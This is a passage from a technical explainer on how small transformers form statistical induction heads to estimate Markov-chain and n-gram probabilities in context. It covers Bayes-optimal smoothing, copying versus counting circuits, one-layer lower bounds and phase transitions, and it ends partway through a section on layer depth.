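# Statistical induction heads: how transformers learn Markov chains and n-grams in context

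## The training task: sequences from random Markov chains

A statistical induction head is a circuit inside a transformer, the neural network architecture used in large language models. It estimates how likely each token is to come next from how often that token followed earlier occurrences of the current token in the same sequence. A token is one symbol of the vocabulary, which is a word or a piece of a word in a real language model and an arbitrary letter or digit in the task described here. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) named the circuit in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They found it in small transformers trained on an artificial task in which every training sequence comes from a different random Markov chain. Most of the evidence about the circuit comes from this task and closely related ones, which are useful because one can often write down the best possible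 prediction and check how close a network gets to it.

### Markov chains and n-gram models

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here, "state" and "token" mean the same thing, and V is the number of possible states. A starting point and a V × V transition matrix describe the chain completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that j follows i, so each row is a probability distribution. In a chain of order m, the next token depends on the last m tokens, and the matrix needs one row for each of the V^m possible contexts. Chains have order 1 unless stated otherwise.

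The smallest interesting case has two states, 0 and 1, and *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) builds most of its theory on it. The chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. Over a long run, wherever it started, it spends a share q/(p + q) of its time in state 0 and p/(p + q) in state 1. These shares make up the stationary distribution, so called because one more step of the chain leaves it unchanged. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the chain is in state 0 for 60% of the time and in state 1 for 40%. Predicting from the stationary distribution alone therefore gives a 40% chance that the next state is 1, but when the current state is 0, the correct probability is 20%.

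N-gram language models apply the same idea to text. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the bigram model with a corpus of questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". A trigram model conditions on the previous two words, and an n-gram model conditions on the previous n−1, so an n-gram model is a Markov chain of order n−1. Even among eight words that Jurafsky and Martin chose because they go together, half of the 64 possible pairs never occur in the corpus. The model gives these pairs a probability of zero, which is almost certainly wrong for some of them.

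In the Markov chain task, transformers have to take their n-gram counts from the single sequence in their context, whereas a classical n-gram model takes them once from a training corpus.

### Next-token training, attention and the residual stream

The transformers discussed here process a sequence from left to right and output a probability distribution over the next token at every position. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the predictions may still improve as a sequence goes on, because the network can use regularities in the tokens so far. Researchers call this in-context learning.

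Each position in the network carries a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that appends each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it. Every intermediate result then keeps its own slot, which makes it easier to follow what each layer contributes.

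Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. For its output at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at every position up to and including t, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Later positions get no weight, because otherwise the network could read the token it is supposed to predict. The scores can depend on the tokens at the two positions, the distance between them, or both. A head can therefore attend to the previous position regardless of which token is there.

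Two extreme cases matter for the circuits. If one score is far above the rest, the head approximately copies the value from that position. If all the scores are equal, the head averages the values equally, and when the values encode token identity, this average gives the frequency of each token in the sequence so far. An attention head can therefore count tokens, provided that its weights fall on the right positions.

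Each layer of a standard transformer also has a feed-forward network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Many of the studies leave it out. The basic model of Edelman and colleagues has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs.

### How the data are made

Edelman and colleagues draw a new transition matrix for each training sequence, sampling each row from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over probability distributions, so each draw is a list of V non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Small values of its parameter alpha give rows that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, and large values give rows close to uniform. At alpha = 1, the usual choice, every possible row is equally likely. They then use the matrix to generate a sequence of T tokens. The network predicts each token from those before it, and training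 shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

The basic experiments use two or three states, sequences of 100 tokens, and 64 sequences per training step. The number of states is small because, as V grows, the stationary distribution of a randomly drawn chain gets closer to uniform, and token frequencies become less useful for predicting the next token.

The setup varies between papers, and some of the differences affect the mathematics. Edelman and colleagues draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution and average the loss over all positions. D'Angelo and colleagues study chains of any order, start each sequence with uniformly random tokens, and score only the prediction after the last token. In both versions, the next token is random even when the transition matrix is known, so no amount of context makes prediction perfect.

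### One chain, K chains, or a new chain for every sequence

Papers on transformers and Markov chains describe their subject in very similar words, but their training data are quite different. The important difference is the number of transition matrices used to generate the training set.

Makkuva and colleagues use a single chain for all sequences, so a network can store the transition matrix in its weights during training and then predict from the current token alone. Something close to this happened in their experiments with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. The trained one-layer network predicted the correct probabilities, and the attention term contributed only about 1% of the size of the vector it fed into. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also uses a single chain, with four states. The chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the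 next state in a cycle. Because a network can do perfectly well on such data without estimating anything from the context, findings about one fixed chain concern how transformers store a matrix.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, instead draw a finite set of K transition matrices before training and generate every sequence from one of them. They use K between 4 and 2,048, ten states and 512 tokens per sequence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, adopt the same scheme. Here the context does matter. A network can use it either to estimate the transition probabilities or to identify which of the K stored chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's matrix.

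Recognizing a training chain takes less data than estimating its transition probabilities from the sequence alone. Suppose there are only two training chains, equally common, and that B follows A with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. After a single transition from A to B, the first chain is nine times as likely as the second, and the best prediction for B after the next A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An estimate that starts from a uniform prior over all possible rows gives only 2/3. But recognition predicts badly on chains outside the training set, so researchers test such models on both kinds of sequence. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), for example, takes its prompts partly from the training pool and partly from newly drawn matrices.

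Each sequence has a new transition matrix drawn from a continuous prior, so the chance of drawing the same matrix twice is zero, and a network cannot succeed by memorizing matrices and recognizing which one produced a sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026) argue more generally in *Learning Source Structure* that when the parameters are fresh each time, a network can learn from training only what the sequences have in common, which is the family of sources and the prior over them. In the basic task, it can learn that the sequences are Markov chains and that the prior over each row of the matrix is uniform. It must infer anything specific to a sequence from that sequence. A network that ignored the context could do no better than give each token a probability of 1/V. Edelman and colleagues work in this setting, as do D'Angelo and colleagues in *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) and Nichani, Damian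 and Lee in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024).

Some tasks mix transitions shared by all sequences with transitions specific to each one. Edelman and colleagues cite an earlier task by Bietti and co-authors in which all sequences share one Markov chain, except that certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same token within a given sequence. A network needs stored bigram probabilities to predict what follows most tokens, but after a trigger it has to copy the successor from earlier in the context.

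The meaning of "Bayes-optimal" depends on the data. In the four-state experiment, it refers to the accuracy of a predictor that knows the true transition matrix. With fresh chains, it refers to the accuracy of the best prediction from the prior and the tokens so far, which is lower at every finite length.

### The counting estimators

Take three states, A, B and C, and the sequence A B A C A B B A. What comes next?

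The unigram estimator uses token frequencies. A has occurred four times in eight, B three times and C once, so A is the most likely continuation, with probability 1/2. The order of the tokens plays no part. On a long sequence from a Markov chain these frequencies settle on the stationary distribution. (They are not quite the best prediction available from frequencies alone. That would take the posterior over stationary distributions, for which, as Edelman and colleagues note, there is no simple formula.)

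The current token is A, so the bigram estimator collects the tokens that followed the three earlier A's, which are B, C and B. The estimate is 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A. Nichani and colleagues describe an induction head's output in these terms, and note that the estimate converges to the true row of the transition matrix as the sequence grows.

The trigram estimator matches the last two tokens, B A. This pair has occurred once before, at the second and third positions, and C came after it, so the estimator assigns all the probability to C.

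Each of the three estimators suits a different kind of chain. For a chain of order 1, the bigram estimator has the right form, while the trigram estimator splits the same evidence over three times as many contexts without any benefit. For a chain of order 2, only the trigram estimator converges to the true probabilities in general, although after eight tokens it is based on a single observation.

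That single observation shows what is wrong with raw counts. Nobody would bet everything on C after seeing B A C once, and the bigram estimator's zero for A is no better founded. The repair follows from the prior. Suppose that the current token is i, that the sequence so far contains N(i) transitions out of i, and that c(i, j) of them went to j. The rows of the matrix are independent draws, so only these N(i) transitions carry information about row i. If the row is p(1), ..., p(V), the probability of the observed transitions is

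p(1)^c(i,1) × p(2)^c(i,2) × ... × p(V)^c(i,V).

Under the uniform prior all rows had the same density to begin with, so by Bayes' rule the posterior density of the row is proportional to this product. The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters c(i, j) + 1. The probability that j comes next is the average of p(j) over the posterior, and that is a ratio of two integrals over all possible rows: the product with one extra factor p(j), divided by the product itself. There is a standard formula for such integrals. With exponents a(1), ..., a(V) the value is

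a(1)! × ... × a(V)! / (a(1) + ... + a(V) + V − 1)!

In the ratio nearly everything cancels. The factorials in the numerators leave c(i, j) + 1, those in the denominators leave N(i) + V, and the result is

P(next token is j) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (N(i) + V).

The Bayes-optimal predictor is therefore the bigram estimator with one added to every transition count, which is known as Laplace smoothing. For any other alpha that is the same in every cell, alpha is added to each count instead, and the denominator becomes N(i) + alpha × V. The formula gives every token probability 1/V when i has not occurred before, and the added counts have little effect once i has occurred a thousand times.

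In the example, V is 3 and N(A) is 3, since the final A has no successor yet. The predicted probabilities are 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A. For a chain of order 2, the same argument applies to each pair of tokens, and adding one to the trigram counts gives 1/2 for C and 1/4 each for A and B.

| Estimator | Matched context | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
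| Bigram | A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Bigram, one added to each count | A | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Trigram | B A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigram, one added to each count | B A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The formula requires that the first token carry no information about the matrix and that the rows be independent. The first condition holds in the set-up of D'Angelo and colleagues. It fails slightly in that of Edelman and colleagues, where the first token is drawn from the stationary distribution, which depends on the matrix, but they point out that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows. Feder and Urbanke deliberately break the second condition by using sources whose rows share a common component. A transition out of B then gives information about what follows A, so the best prediction can no longer be made from the counts in one row alone.

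### Telling which estimator a model resembles

The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over predictions. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. If C comes next in the example, the loss is −ln(1/8), or about 2.08 nats, for the unigram estimator and −ln(1/3), or about 1.10 nats, for the add-one bigram estimator. If A comes next, the raw bigram estimator's loss is infinite because it assigned A zero probability.

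The average loss has a minimum above zero because the tokens are random. For the two-state chain with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, this minimum is about 0.545 nats per token, by the formula in Makkuva and colleagues. Always predicting the stationary distribution gives a loss of about 0.673, so knowing the current state lowers the loss by 0.128 nats.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the general form of such differences. For two distributions p and q over the next token, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of p and q. If p is the true distribution, the expected loss of predicting q is the entropy of p, which no prediction can reduce, plus the KL divergence from p to q. Under its assumptions, the add-one formula gives the true distribution of the next token given the prior and the tokens so far, so any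 other prediction has a higher expected loss.

KL divergence can also compare a model with an estimator, which is how researchers find out what a network has learned at a given point in training. Suppose a transformer, given the eight tokens above, assigns 0.45 to A, 0.40 to B and 0.15 to C. The divergence of this output from the unigram estimator is about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.21 from the add-one bigram estimator and 0.34 from the add-one trigram estimator. One sequence is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds over many sequences, the model is predicting from token frequencies. Edelman and colleagues plot these divergences over the course of training. The plots show which estimator a model is closest to when it stops improving, which the loss curve alone would not show.

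The comparison works only where the estimators' predictions differ. When Edelman and colleagues tried more states, 100 tokens were too few to separate unigram from bigram predictions clearly, so they used 200. Gibson and colleagues had a similar problem with many training chains. The model was close to two frequency-based predictors, one that estimates and one that recalls stored chains, because both were nearly uniform. Park and colleagues add a check that does not require the right list of candidates. They shuffle the input tokens, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the transitions, and measure how much the model's predictions change. A unigram predictor's output should hardly change.

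Feder and Urbanke separate two sources of error to measure how good a model is, rather than which estimator it resembles. They define regret as the average KL divergence from the true row to the model's prediction. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret, because a short sequence leaves the row uncertain. Subtracting that regret from a transformer's gives the error that better weights could have avoided. This difference is never negative on sequences drawn from the training prior.

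These are all measurements of outputs. A network could in principle compute bigram probabilities in several ways, so showing that it uses an induction head requires looking at which positions it attends to.

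## How a two-layer transformer counts transitions instead of copying the last match

To estimate what follows A, an attention head has to average the tokens that came right after earlier A's. A first-layer head can't pick out these tokens by checking what precedes them, because its scores depend only on the two tokens being compared and the distance between them. In a two-layer transformer, the first layer writes each token's left neighbour into the residual stream, and the second layer attends to positions whose left neighbour matches the current token. When Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on three-state chains, the loss stayed at about the level of the unigram estimator, even with roughly ten times as much training.

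### The weights, step by step

Edelman and colleagues prove that one head per layer is enough by writing down weights that count transitions. The residual stream in their construction has three blocks of V entries each. The first block holds a one-hot encoding of the token at that position, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The other two blocks start as all zeros.

The first layer acts as a previous-token head, with attention scores that depend only on distance. The position one step back gets a score s, and every other position gets 0. When s is large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the previous position, and the value matrix copies that position's first block into the current position's second block. Each position then holds its own token in block 1 and the token before it in block 2.

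In the second layer, distance plays no part. The query is block 1 at the current position, and the key is block 2 at the position under comparison. The dot product of two one-hot encodings is 1 if they stand for the same token and 0 otherwise. After multiplication by s, this gives

score of position j, seen from position t = s if the token at j − 1 equals the token at t, and 0 otherwise.

The value matrix copies block 1 of the attended positions into block 3 of the current position. All the matching positions have the same score, so they get equal weights, and block 3 holds the average of their one-hot encodings. The final readout uses only this block.

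For the sequence A B A C A B B A, the circuit predicts the next token from position 8, where the current token is A:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (block 1) | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Previous token (block 2) | none | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |
| Second-layer attention | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Attention falls on positions 2, 4 and 6, which hold B, C and B. The output is 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A, which matches the bigram estimator. If the sequence ended in A A, the last position would match itself, which is correct because it records a transition from A to A.

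The first position has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so a softmax head records the first token as its own predecessor. In the example, position 1 would then count as a fourth match, and the output would be 1/2 for B and 1/4 each for A and C. The proof by Edelman and colleagues covers positions from the second onwards, and the same false match appears as an extra term in their calculation for a simplified model. It adds at most one false count, which hardly matters after a hundred tokens, and a special start-of-sequence token would remove it.

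The construction reaches the bigram estimator only in the limit of large s. At a finite s, and leaving the first position aside, every position gets a relative weight of 1 and each match gets an extra e^s − 1. With c(i, j) and N(i) as before for the transition counts, and n(j) for the number of times j occurs in the sequence, the output for token j is

((e^s − 1) × c(i, j) + n(j)) / ((e^s − 1) × N(i) + T).

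This is a mixture of bigram and unigram counts. At s = 0 it is the unigram estimator. At s = 2 the example gives 0.15 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.27 for C, which is closer to the add-one estimates of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 than the raw counts are. D'Angelo and colleagues describe soft matching as a smoothed estimator over partial matches, and extend their analysis to higher-order chains. But a fixed s is an imperfect substitute for pseudo-counts, because N(i) and T grow together, so the unigram share does not shrink as evidence accumulates. With three equally common states, that share stays at about a third for s = 2 and about 2% for s = 5. If the current token is new to the sequence, no position matches and the head falls back on token frequencies, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor would give every token 1/V.

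To check whether training finds such weights, Edelman and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of a trained network on a sample sequence ending in the state 2. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it. In the second, the final 2 attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2's. Gibson and colleagues ran a stronger test on networks with MLPs, trained on enough ten-state chains to favour estimation. They replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average over a batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed the same two-step circuit. However, the second layer took its queries, keys and values mainly from the output of the first MLP, which the construction lacks, so the trained networks had learned the same algorithm with a different arrangement of weights.

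### From frequencies to log-probabilities

The circuit outputs frequencies, but the softmax at the end of the network exponentiates its inputs, called logits, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the network to predict a distribution p, its logits must therefore equal ln p, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Suppose a two-state chain has a row of transition probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the context is long enough to estimate them accurately. If the network uses the frequencies as logits, it gives the more likely state a probability of e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1), or about 0.69, instead of 0.9. Two frequencies can't differ by more than 1, so the network could never predict one token to be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely as another.

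Edelman and colleagues note the mismatch in a footnote and correct for it with a readout that turns each frequency x into ax + b, a linear approximation to the logarithm. Since b is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax, and only the scale a affects the prediction.

Edelman and colleagues report that the linear readout can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice, even though a straight line can't match a logarithm near zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. A calculation for two states with uniformly drawn rows makes this plausible. When the context is long enough to reveal the row, the best scale is about 2.6, which turns frequencies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 into probabilities of 0.63, 0.83 and 0.89. The average excess loss is then about 0.005 nats, compared with 0.067 without scaling and 0.193 for a network that always guesses 50–50.

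The approximation is worst for nearly deterministic rows. A frequency of 1 becomes a predicted probability of 0.93, however often the transition has occurred. That is sensibly cautious after a few observations, but the add-one estimator passes 0.93 after 13 observations without an exception and keeps rising. The basic model has no MLP, but adding one after the second attention layer could bend the line into something closer to a logarithm.

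### Copying the token after a single match

Elhage and co-authors described induction heads in 2021 as a copying mechanism. If A B occurred earlier and the current token is A, the head predicts B. Edelman and colleagues summarize the mechanism as retrieving the token that followed the most recent occurrence of the current one. The construction above uses the same previous-token head in its first layer, but its second layer handles multiple matches differently. Its scores have no positional term, so it averages over all the matches. A strong enough bonus for recent positions would make it copy the last one. In the sequence A B A C A B B A, the last A before the current one is at position 5, so a head that copies the last match would predict B and ignore the C.

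Researchers usually identify induction heads in language models by what they do on random text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the tokens it attends to (copying). One head in the paper's 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 out of 1 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

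*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measures prefix matching in a typical way. The researchers draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the 4% most common and 4% least common, and repeat the block four times. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token to the tokens that came directly after that token's earlier occurrences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more. Random tokens are useful because the model can't predict them from ordinary word statistics, a reason also given in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024).

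This test does not distinguish copying from counting. Apart from chance repeats within the block, each token has exactly one earlier occurrence during the second pass, so the head has only one position to attend to. Later passes have more matches, but the same token follows all of them, so averaging gives the same prediction as copying any one of them. A statistical induction head would therefore get a perfect score. Distinguishing the two requires sequences in which the same token has been followed by different tokens, as often happens in random Markov chains.

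Copying the successor of the last match can be less accurate than always guessing the likeliest next state. If the current row is p(1), ..., p(V), two successive draws from it agree with probability p(1)² + ... + p(V)², which is how often copying is right. For a row of 0.6 and 0.4, copying is right 52% of the time, while always guessing the likelier state is right 60% of the time. For a row of 0.99 and 0.01, the rates are 98% and 99%.

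The Dirichlet parameter alpha controls how common such lopsided rows are. The table compares two predictors on three-state chains. The first makes the best possible prediction from a single earlier successor of the current token, giving that successor a probability of (1 + alpha) / (1 + 3 × alpha). The second uses the true transition probabilities in the row, which the estimates from counting approach as matches accumulate. A uniform guess has a loss of 1.10 nats.

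| alpha | Chance that the last successor comes next again | Loss from one match (nats) | Loss when the row is known (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

At alpha = 0.01, one match provides 93% of the possible improvement over uniform guessing, so a copying head would do nearly as well as a counting one. At alpha = 1, it provides only 22%. Both figures overstate how well copying works, because they assume the network gives the copied token the right probability. A head that put all the probability on that token would have an infinite expected loss on any row that is not deterministic.

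### Copying combined with statistics in the weights

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed the trigger-token task in *Birth of a Transformer*, where copying one match is correct after a trigger but wrong elsewhere. The shared Markov chain has 65 characters as its states, and its probabilities come from character pairs in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Within a sequence, the same character always follows a given trigger. This is called the trigger's output character, and it is usually drawn uniformly at random. The triggers are either the same in every sequence or redrawn for each one.

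The rows for the triggers are deterministic, so one occurrence is enough to learn each one. A two-layer transformer predicted the output characters after their first appearance with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were fixed and 95% when they varied. A one-layer network reached about 55%. In the networks trained with fixed triggers, the second-layer head was active only after those characters. With varying triggers, it responded to any repeated character, and the network then had to determine whether to use the match in its prediction.

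To find where the two kinds of knowledge are stored, Bietti and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which some of the weights stay at their random starting values. They treat each trained weight matrix as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors and returns the second vector of a pair when given the first. This works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so the pairs barely interfere. For the same reason, the residual stream doesn't need separate blocks. A fixed random matrix turns the previous token's encoding into a new vector that the second layer can distinguish from the current token's encoding, so both can share the same space. The networks used 128 dimensions, whereas three separate blocks for 65 characters would have needed 195.

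The memories for the copying circuit link each position to the one before it, each trigger to its altered encoding, and each attended token to the corresponding output. A feed-forward layer can hold the shared chain as a table of ln p(j | i) for every pair of characters. Training can store these logarithms directly, so the table avoids the mismatch between frequencies and logarithms.

The network adds the logits of the two predictions, which can conflict. If the triggers are fixed, the network can avoid the conflict by leaving those characters out of the stored table. When the triggers vary, which prediction should win depends on the sequence. Bietti and colleagues observed that the network often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the stored statistics when the copied character was already among the statistics' top predictions.

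This roughly matches Bayes' rule, under which a single match is strong evidence of a trigger only if the match would otherwise be unlikely. Suppose a character has a 10% chance of being a trigger and its one earlier successor was x. The odds that it is a trigger are 0.1 × 1/65 to 0.9 × p, where p is the probability of x after this character in the shared chain. If p is 0.001, the character is a trigger with probability 63%. If p is 0.3, the probability is 0.6%, because x often follows this character anyway.

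The network learned the shared chain quickly and the copying circuit more slowly. When Bietti and colleagues trained the copying circuit alone, attention learned to find the right positions only after the output matrix had learned to map attended characters to predictions. The previous-token head learned its job much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. They suggest this is because a trigger usually first appears early, and the network needs only that first appearance. A head that has to count transitions cannot rely on early positions alone, because every later transition adds evidence.

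Networks trained to copy uniformly drawn output characters also worked well on other output distributions. When the training outputs came from the shared bigram probabilities, accuracy fell on outputs that were unlikely under those probabilities. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses a simpler version of the task, with one trigger and one output per sequence, drawn from separate parts of the vocabulary.

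Induction heads can form without deterministic repetition if each sequence has its own Markov chain. The networks of Edelman and colleagues formed them on such data, where no repetition was guaranteed. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) argues that sequences from a pure bigram model often lack consistent repeated patterns, and that this prevents an induction head from emerging. That is reasonable when all sequences share one chain, which a network can simply memorize, but it does not hold when the chain differs from sequence to sequence.

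### A theory of how the previous-token head emerges

Copying and counting both use a previous-token head in the first layer, so a theory of how that head arises applies to both. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study this head in isolation and call it a copy head. Their network has a single attention layer and must output the previous token at each position in a sequence of independent random tokens. They examine how the attention pattern depends on the number of training sequences.

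Researchers have calculated which attention patterns are most probable given the data and a prior over the network's weights. The attention matrix for a sequence of T tokens has T × T entries, but the symmetry of the task lets them describe it with two numbers, which measure how strongly the head attends to all positions equally and how strongly it attends to the previous one. Equal attention gives only token frequencies, so the two patterns correspond to the first-layer behaviour behind the unigram and bigram estimators, respectively.

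With softmax attention, uniform attention and copying are separate optima. Uniform attention is better when there is little data. The copying optimum improves as the number of sequences grows, and it overtakes uniform attention at about 300 sequences in the main experiment. The most probable pattern then jumps from uniform attention to copying, and the loss drops abruptly. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition.

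Part of the reason is how softmax works. Among 25 positions, the previous token gets half the attention only if its score exceeds the others by ln 24, about 3.2. The prior penalizes large scores in proportion to their square, so a sharp pattern incurs a large fixed penalty that the gain in accuracy has to outweigh. For long sequences, the data required grows roughly as T × (ln T)².

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and behaves quite differently. The head starts by attending to nothing. Uniform attention then grows continuously, which is a second-order phase transition, and later gives way gradually to copying. Uniform attention begins at about 23 sequences according to the theory, but at about 100 according to the description of the experiments. Copying becomes favourable at around 320 sequences, and this threshold grows as T^(3/2) × V^(1/2), faster than the one for softmax attention.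 Many proofs about induction heads use linear attention as a simplification, so they may make the circuit's emergence look smoother than it is in a standard transformer.

The predictions closely matched networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, and weights sampled from the posterior. Lavie and colleagues reported only the linear-attention runs that reached the best optimum, whereas every softmax run reached it. They conclude that copying in softmax attention begins without any earlier sign in an observable quantity.

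That conclusion has a narrow scope. The transition occurs as the amount of training data increases from one network to the next, while the sudden drops on the Markov chain task occur during the training of a single network that continually sees new sequences. Lavie and colleagues also train the head directly on what to copy. In the full circuit, storing the previous token in the first layer doesn't reduce the loss until the second layer starts to use it. They name a two-layer transformer with causal masking as the natural next step, and leave open whether the transition would still be first-order there.

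## Depth and heads needed for longer contexts

Edelman and colleagues' one-layer transformers stayed at the unigram loss even with much longer training, and adding MLPs or changing the positional encoding made no difference. Two layers with one head each are enough for chains of order 1. For a chain of order m, the network has to match m tokens at once, which seems to require more heads, more layers, or both.

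### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length T for it to copy the token that followed the current token's most recent earlier occurrence. They measure size as the number of heads times the dimension of the residual stream times the bits of precision. The bound holds even with only three symbols. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about log T bits of precision.

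The proof uses the transformer as a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know the i-th one. Alice doesn't know i and can send only one message, so the message needs at least k bits to cover every case. They build a sequence that alternates Bob's tokens with Alice's bits. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before all the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A transformer that solves the copying task must output 0, the bit Bob wants.

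In a one-layer transformer, each position's contribution to the attention sum depends only on its own token, its place in the sequence, and the final "?". Alice can therefore sum her positions' contributions without knowing where Bob put his "?". For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and their total weight, and Bob adds his own terms. If this always gives the right bit, the message must contain k bits, and its length is at most a constant times the transformer's size. The argument fails with two layers because the vectors at Alice's positions may already contain Bob's neighbouring tokens when the second layer reads them.

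The bound also applies to exact counting. In these sequences "?" occurs only once earlier, so the bigram estimator puts all its probability on the token that a copying head would choose. But the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't specify the constant. The networks of Edelman and colleagues had 16 dimensions and read 100 tokens. With one head and 32-bit numbers, their size is 512, so the bound doesn't rule out success at that length. A one-layer network could in principle give every position its own coordinate and leave the matching to a complicated output function, but the training runs didn't produce such a solution.

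Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give a bound with explicit constants for order 3 and three states. It allows MLPs and layer normalization, an operation that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a one-layer transformer with H heads, dimension d and p bits matches the counting estimator to within 1/(3T), then

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3.

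2H + d must be at least 33 for 1,000 tokens and 10 bits, and at least about 1,960 for 100,000 tokens and 17 bits. Small one-layer transformers also fail to recognize correctly nested brackets, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025).

### One copying head for each earlier token

The two-layer circuit extends directly to order m by using m heads in the first layer. Head 1 copies the token one step back, head 2 copies the token two steps back, and so on, each into its own block of the residual stream. Every position then holds its own token and the m tokens before it. As in the original circuit, the first layer attends by position and the second by token similarity. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that this division is sufficient for copying.

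The second layer still has one head. Its query contains the last m tokens, including the current one, and the key at position j contains the m tokens before j. In the weights that Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, write out, the score counts the agreements:

score of position j, seen from position t = s × (number of l from 1 to m for which the token at j − l equals the token at t + 1 − l).

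In the sequence A B A C A B B A, the last two tokens are B A. For a chain of order 2, the head looks for positions with A one step back and B two steps back:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| One back | none | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |
| Two back | none | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Agreements | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

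Only position 4 matches in both places, and it holds C. When s is large, all the attention goes to position 4 and the output is C with probability 1, the same as the trigram estimator. At s = 5, position 4 gets 98% of the attention, and partial matches get nearly all the rest. If B A had occurred several times, the head would average the tokens that followed each occurrence.

Varre and colleagues also show that switching off the heads for the more distant tokens turns the same network into an estimator for a shorter context. The construction needs a wider residual stream as the order grows. In the version by Rajaraman and colleagues, the stream has (m + 2) × V + m + 1 dimensions for order m and V states. With three states, that is 15 dimensions at order 2 and 39 at order 8.

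Early experiments suggested that the extra heads were necessary. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on chains of order 2. Those with three heads in each layer came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, while those with one head did no better than the bigram estimator. Rajaraman and colleagues then trained single-head transformers for longer, with MLPs and layer normalization. Two-layer models reached a low loss on chains of order up to 4, and three-layer models on chains of order up to 8, the highest they tried.

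### Doubling the window with each layer

Extra layers can replace the extra heads. If the head in the first layer attends one step back, each position then holds two tokens, its own and the previous one. If the head in the second layer attends two steps back, each position gains two more. In the example, position 8 first holds A and B, from positions 8 and 7. It then receives B and A from position 6, which gives it the last four tokens. The head in the next layer attends four steps back, which doubles the window again to eight tokens.

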